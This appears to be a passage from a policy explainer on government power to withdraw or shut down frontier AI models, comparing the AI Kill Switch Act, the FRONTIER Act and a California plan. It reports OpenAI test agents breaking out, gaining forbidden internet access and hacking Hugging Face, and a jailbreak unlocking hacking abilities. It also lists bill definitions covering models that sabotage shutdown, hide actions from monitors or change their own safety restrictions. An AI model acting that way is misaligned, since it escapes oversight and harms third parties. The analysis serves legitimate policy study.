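Withdrawing the hosted version after a model's weights have been stolen could make things worse, because security teams would lose the only tool that matches the one the thief still has. A government would do better to help find the copy and ask cloud companies to look for anyone running it. But if the theft is still under way, disconnecting the machines that hold the weights may prevent the thief from getting a complete copy. That requires an order covering the developer's internal network rather than its customers' access.

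For an open-weight model, officials have to act before the weights are published. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Only selected security partners could use the model during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An order from the Chinese government could have stopped the release in those two weeks. By October the weights were out, and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyberattacks. Anyone with the weights could then remove the safeguards Z.ai had added.

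### Is an order from one country futile?

If one country withdraws a model, attackers can use another country's. Britain's Cabinet Office relied on a version of this argument when it rejected a kill switch. An article in Just Security argues that safeguards can work only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open-weight models.

The argument is strongest for a country that does not host the developer. In June the United States could make Anthropic switch off both models worldwide, but it had no such power over the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7. That model could also produce the exploit in Amazon's report, so no American order could have made much difference for that particular task.

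For tasks that only the leading model can do, the host country's order works until another developer catches up. In the invented example, if nobody has an equal substitute on the first day but the share of users who find one rises steadily to 80% after six months, the order prevents about 8.4 of the ten crimes expected each month in the first month and only 2.4 in the sixth. It still prevents about 32 out of 60 over the whole period, but most of the benefit comes early, while the harm to ordinary users continues every month.

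Six months is realistic for this example, given how far open-weight models have trailed in cyberattack ability. But the gap can be much smaller on particular tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, when it was announced, beating the two-month-old Fable 5. It still trailed Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. A government deciding whether to keep a two-month-old order in force would have needed to know which of these abilities it was worried about.

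### What officials would need to know on the day

The most important fact is what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. Testers can quickly make a first estimate of this by giving the same task to several other models, including the best open-weight one. A government laboratory with the prompts could probably have done this in a day for the exploit in Amazon's report.

Anthropic has since published a draft of its severity scale for jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4 and builds on this comparison. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however easy it is to use. In one example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same behaviour scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

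The scale can help officials ask the right questions, but they should be wary of relying on the developer's answers. Widely available tools may each do part of a job that the jailbroken model does from start to finish, and a developer that wants to keep selling the model has a reason to claim it adds nothing to what those tools can do. Anthropic does let raters raise a score if the calculation understates the risk, but it doesn't let them lower one.

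Officials also need to know where the dangerous activity is happening. If customers are causing the harm, officials can close public access. If the model is running inside the company, they need to stop the internal work, and if copies of the weights are outside the company, they need to find them. They should also ask whether the developer can block only the dangerous function, how long a proper fix would take, and which defenders would lose a tool they use. Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the July attack with open-weight models, so an order against hosted models would not have interrupted that work, but it might have interrupted another victim's.

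First reports of an incident can mislead officials. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to go on sale. A week later, it said that the second model was a research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped in the attack. An official who acted on the first report could easily have blocked the release of a model that had no part in the attack.

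Firm evidence took longer. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over almost three weeks and published on 26 August. They had so many long transcripts that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. After their early drafts, they also asked OpenAI for more data and received it. An emergency order cannot wait for an investigation like that. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the most serious ones, which would at least give officials something to consult on the first day.

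### False alarms and missed dangers

A government that waits for better evidence may let an attack happen, but acting sooner may mean shutting down a harmless model. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do and how likely the danger is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs bystanders $100 million a day, officials see a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a conclusive test takes two days. Shutting the model down during the test costs $200 million whatever the result. That is worth paying only if two days offline would prevent more than $2 billion of harm if the danger is real.

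The harm at stake has to be larger still, because an order prevents only part of it. In the earlier example with an equal substitute, the order prevented 18% of the crimes. At that rate, acting before the test makes sense only if attackers would otherwise do about $11 billion of damage in two days. With no substitute, the order prevents 90% of the crimes, and about $2.2 billion of damage is enough to justify acting. Checking for substitutes is therefore one of the quickest and most valuable things officials can do in the first hours.

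The best argument for withdrawing a model before the danger is confirmed is that the government can restore the model later if the alarm was false, but can't undo a disaster. That is a good reason to accept more false alarms than missed dangers, particularly where many people could die, but not to act on every alarm. Officials may also be too ready to act, because the public would blame them for a catastrophe they could have stopped but would probably forget a few lost days of work. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the June withdrawal was close to a false alarm.

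A false alarm inside a company does much less harm. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unauthorised messages. In early July, the security team repaired a system that the agents had overloaded and accidentally erased the messages. The people leading the repair did not know what the messages were, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Pausing the tests to find out would have delayed some research without harming the public.

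OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is sensible for a test when pausing it would affect few people outside the company. A government that applied the rule to a model with hundreds of millions of users would probably shut the model down repeatedly over reports that nobody could disprove in half an hour.

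## What laws on emergency withdrawal have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would give federal officials a power designed to stop dangerous AI models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could act once a model had misbehaved or caused serious harm. The FRONTIER Act would let them act before a catastrophe, but their orders would expire. Neither bill has become law. Only the FRONTIER Act could plausibly have supported an order against Fable 5 in June, and Commerce would have had to give a much better explanation than it did. California's governor also wants a shutdown power for his state.

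| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Companies covered | Those earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
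| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Evidence | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons |
| Measures | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown, in proportion to the incident | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use, for everyone or for some people or purposes |
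| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at the Commerce Department; in most cases, no court until there is a final order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and ten years in prison if wilful |

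### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would first require large AI companies to build controls that let them stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down.

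When Homeland Security writes the detailed rules, it would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one function, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which seems to borrow from O'Brien and colleagues. This may be the most useful part of the bill, since Anthropic could not block only some of its users in June. But the department could consider the milder measures and still leave them out.

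The bill covers companies that run a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offer it through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Cloud companies could therefore receive orders directly if they earn enough from such systems. A developer that only publishes weights for others to run is apparently exempt. Read literally, the revenue test might also exempt a new model, since it is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025. But Homeland Security would surely count revenue from all of a company's large systems, and it could update the definition by rule.

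The emergency power depends on a covered incident, which can be any of four things:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
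- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of the four require no harm. A model that hid one trivial action from its monitors would give the Secretary grounds for an order, and only the requirement that orders be proportionate would prevent a shutdown. The threshold for misuse by people is very high. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the Secretary would generally have to wait until ten people had died before issuing an order. Waiting for an incident makes some sense when a model misbehaves, because a small early incident can serve as a warning, but the first incident of misuse may already be a disaster.

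Once it received an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check, on site if necessary, and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

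The bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks to satisfy the government in June. A company that needed that long would miss the 48-hour deadline well before it had a fix, and the Secretary would have no duty to review the case again.

The maximum fine would roughly cancel what Anthropic gained by leaving Fable 5 on, if the model brought in 11% of the company's revenue. That was Fable 5's share of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools in late August. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $178 million a day in July, so an 11% share would be about $20 million a day.

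### Incidents during tests

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But that attack might not count as a covered incident, because the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time.

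The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". OpenAI could also argue that the prototype mainly responsible was not covered technology for this purpose, because OpenAI never offered it to customers. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind when they wrote the exception.

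Some exception for testing is necessary because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them or resisting shutdown, and a developer would test less if each success could lead to a withdrawal order. Congress could keep the exception but limit it to behaviour that affects no one outside the test.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 adds the emergency power, which covers developing a model and using it inside the company, as well as releasing it to customers.

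The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute in one of three ways: by providing help, not publicly available, with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

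The bill also requires an imminent risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster would come in three years, so this requirement restricts the Secretary less than it seems to.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get a warning first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

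Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the company could fix the problem, describe how. The company could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to decide within 14 days. Under these rules, Anthropic would have known from the start much of what it spent two weeks finding out in June.

The company could also ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. Commerce would have to hand over all the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill makes no exception to this disclosure requirement for classified intelligence, which could tempt officials to leave their real reason out of an order when it came from a secret source.

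The hearing offers companies limited protection because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, "adequate" is not defined, and the decision can take 30 days. A company that applied on the tenth day of the order might not get a decision until the fortieth, five days before the order would lapse on its own.

Under the bill with the more careful procedure, no court could block or review a provisional order until a final order is issued, which could take up to 45 days. The only exception is a claim that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. After a final order, a federal court in Washington could review the case, but it could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to the appeals court on the first day.

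### How far the exclusivity goes

The FRONTIER Act would also make Section 8 the only means by which any federal agency or official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that developing, releasing or using it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting the model, if officials take it "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

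Federal powers that rest on other grounds would remain. The Federal Trade Commission could still seek an injunction against a company for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier it considered unreliable. The Commerce Department could still use export controls to address a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, at least if it could show that this was its real concern.

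Officials who thought a model might cause thousands of deaths would have to give reasons, set conditions and accept an end date. If they feared something less serious, they could use an older law with fewer safeguards. An official might therefore understate the danger to avoid the stricter procedure.

Officials would probably also keep making voluntary requests. Their request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 limited the model's release, so the clause might cover a similar request about a catastrophic danger. But declaring a voluntary request unenforceable would change nothing, because it was never binding, and a developer that had agreed to it would be unlikely to sue.

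If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. Under the exclusivity clause, no other law authorises action on this ground unless it expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If a model had already killed ten people and seemed likely to kill hundreds more, Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but the developer could argue that only Commerce had the power. Adding a reference to section 8 to the AI Kill Switch Act would prevent that argument.

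### Would either bill have allowed the June order?

The AI Kill Switch Act almost certainly would not have authorized the withdrawal of Fable 5. Nobody is known to have died or lost $100 million because of the technique in Amazon's report, and the model did not resist a shutdown or hide from its monitors. The government could have argued that Fable 5 qualified under the bill because it pursued a goal Anthropic never intended. But the model was doing what Amazon's researchers had asked, and their work looks like structured testing, which the bill excludes. The suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group would not have justified an order either, because it concerned people's conduct rather than the model's.

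The FRONTIER Act might have allowed an order, but not the letter Lutnick sent. On the evening of 12 June, he had Amazon's warning, calls from other companies, and a theory that the jailbreak gave the public Mythos's hacking abilities. If he believed this could lead to an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, he could have made a preliminary determination, and no court could have examined his reasons for up to 45 days.

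Under the bill, the Secretary would have had to describe the dangerous behaviour, set conditions for lifting the order and say what repair would be enough. The bill lets him define a restriction by the absence of a safeguard, so he could have limited the ban on Fable 5 to the time it lacked a safeguard against the technique. He would also have had to offer a chance to fix the problem first, but the bill sets no minimum time for this, so the requirement might have changed little. By Anthropic's account, officials gave it 90 minutes.

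A final order would have been much harder to justify. The main dispute would have been whether the exploit counted as help that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that it was available because other models could produce it too. But another part of the definition excludes dangerous information only if people can find it in a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The government could have argued from this that Congress did not want a model's dangerous abilities to be excused because other models share them.

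The court's choice between these readings would greatly affect how long the government's power over a model lasted. On Anthropic's reading, the government would lose its power over a model's weapons advice as soon as a rival could give the same advice. For hacking, rivals have recently taken about six months to catch up. On the government's reading, the government could keep a model offline long after the order had stopped protecting anyone.

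The exclusivity clause might not have invalidated the export-control letter either, because Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which is on its face a different ground. Anthropic could have argued that this was not the real ground, because Sacks's public account was all about the jailbreak.

The bill would have changed the timetable only slightly. If Anthropic had applied on 13 June to have an order lifted, Lutnick would have had to answer by 27 June, three days before he withdrew the controls. Legion LegalTech would have been worse off. In its lawsuit of 23 June, the company argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and a court would have had no jurisdiction to hear that argument about a provisional order.

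### California's plan

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom asked a group of experts how companies and the state could make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The group included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

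The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists several new powers. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. It could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and in an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown. "Immediate" presumably means a company would have to obey the order before challenging it in court.

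The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign the legislation. A proposed ballot initiative would instead create a state commission with the power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

Unlike Italy or Britain, California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so its courts could enforce a withdrawal order against them. But a state order to shut a model down worldwide would face an immediate constitutional challenge, because states generally may not regulate commerce across the whole country. An order covering only Californians would protect few people.

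The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic risk in disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of this kind of law. Emergency shutdown is not among the three areas, and the bill's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. As written, the bill would therefore block California's independent testing but perhaps leave its shutdown power in place. The state could then switch off a model without having been able to make the developer test it.

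### Who should decide?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The two federal bills do specify who would decide, in each case a cabinet member whom the president can instruct and dismiss. Lutnick was likewise acting on Trump's instructions in June.

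Dario Amodei supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but he worries about favouritism and wants safeguards against political use of that power.

The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards that would help show whether the government had treated similar models differently. The Secretary must give written reasons, and must apply any test methods that the department has published before making a final order. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. But neither bill requires the Secretary to test the closest rivals before singling out one company, which would have been the most useful check in June.

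The limits on courts would do the most harm if an order were political. A company can challenge a provisional order only by claiming that the power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a company that says the Secretary used a valid power to punish it for criticising the government. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, so the company might still get a hearing, but it would have to spend the first days of the shutdown arguing about whether the court could hear its case.

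Technical staff would have little power to stop a bad order. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would depend on the Commerce Secretary for the job, and the Secretary could overrule any advice. The department's testers may not be very independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at Commerce's AI safety centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

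Supporters of a cabinet decision can reply that an elected president should be accountable for an emergency affecting national security. A president who wrongly shut down a popular model would face political consequences that a panel of experts would not. This is a fair reason to let a Secretary order a withdrawal for the first few days, but a weaker reason to let it last 45 days without a judge. Courts can consider an urgent request within days, and a judge could at least check that some evidence existed and that the order was no wider than necessary.

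### On what proof?

There is no agreed standard for how much evidence an emergency requires. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety plans take different approaches. RAND adds that detection relies heavily on developers' tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. An official deciding on the first day whether to order a withdrawal may therefore have to rely solely on the company's account.

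Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official must believe that an incident has already happened before ordering a withdrawal, but the Act sets no standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act allows a withdrawal on weak evidence of future harm at first, then requires stronger evidence as time passes. The FRONTIER Act's approach fits the danger better, because testers can learn a great deal in the first week.

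But 45 days is too long for a preliminary judgement about a model with hundreds of millions of users. A limit of a week or two, with a judge's approval required for anything longer, would give officials time to compare the model with its rivals.

### Arguments about the switch itself

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate shows "how nontechnical various people are". He told NBC that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The attack on Hugging Face supports his preference, since OpenAI had not run its monitors on the test involved. A legal power to order a shutdown could still be useful, because it works best while developers can switch off the models they host, as they still can, and because monitoring helps only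 if someone can act on what it finds.

Other critics think a switch would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An opinion article on CyberScoop also opposes the bill, arguing that if the government had its own remote switch for every major model, hackers would try to get hold of it and could use it to take away defenders' tools during an attack.

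Under the bill, Homeland Security would send an order rather than have such a switch, and the company would carry out the order with controls much like those Anthropic already had in June. The risk would come from forged or mistaken orders and from badly protected controls inside the company. Homeland Security could reduce both by making companies confirm each order through a second channel and require two people to carry it out.

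Lieu mainly argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. Moran says that AI should keep advancing and presents the bill as compatible with that. MacKenzie, speaking for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

Supporters of the bills can also answer people who fear giving the government a new power by pointing to June, when officials without a suitable law used an unsuitable one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) relays Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs such orders. Rejecting both bills would leave officials able to use unsuitable laws again. This argument is much stronger for the FRONTIER Act, which would at least partly restrict the older powers, than for the AI Kill Switch Act, which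 would add a new power and leave the older ones unchanged.

### Prospects after the elections

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September Congress was far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation. On 14 September he dismissed new guardrails, complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said he did not want to lose America's lead over China (WPLG's *The Latest* (2026)). The same month, the Senate blocked a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy. It would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down.

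Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that he hoped they would pass the AI Kill Switch Act. He cited his group's own poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Lieu had been pressing for a vote before the end of 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

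Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, so either bill would need many Republican votes or his consent. Both bills have a Republican sponsor, and Giella suggests that AI is one of the few subjects on which Trump might have to reconsider.

The White House showed little sign of alarm after the elections. When failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found no cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said "we don't see a crisis coming down", but added that the government had to be prepared for everything.

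Closer supervision may arrive before any new law. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, expects more congressional investigations in 2027. It tells AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and check that these commitments match what they tell Congress and the states. Anthropic made several voluntary commitments while Fable 5 was offline.
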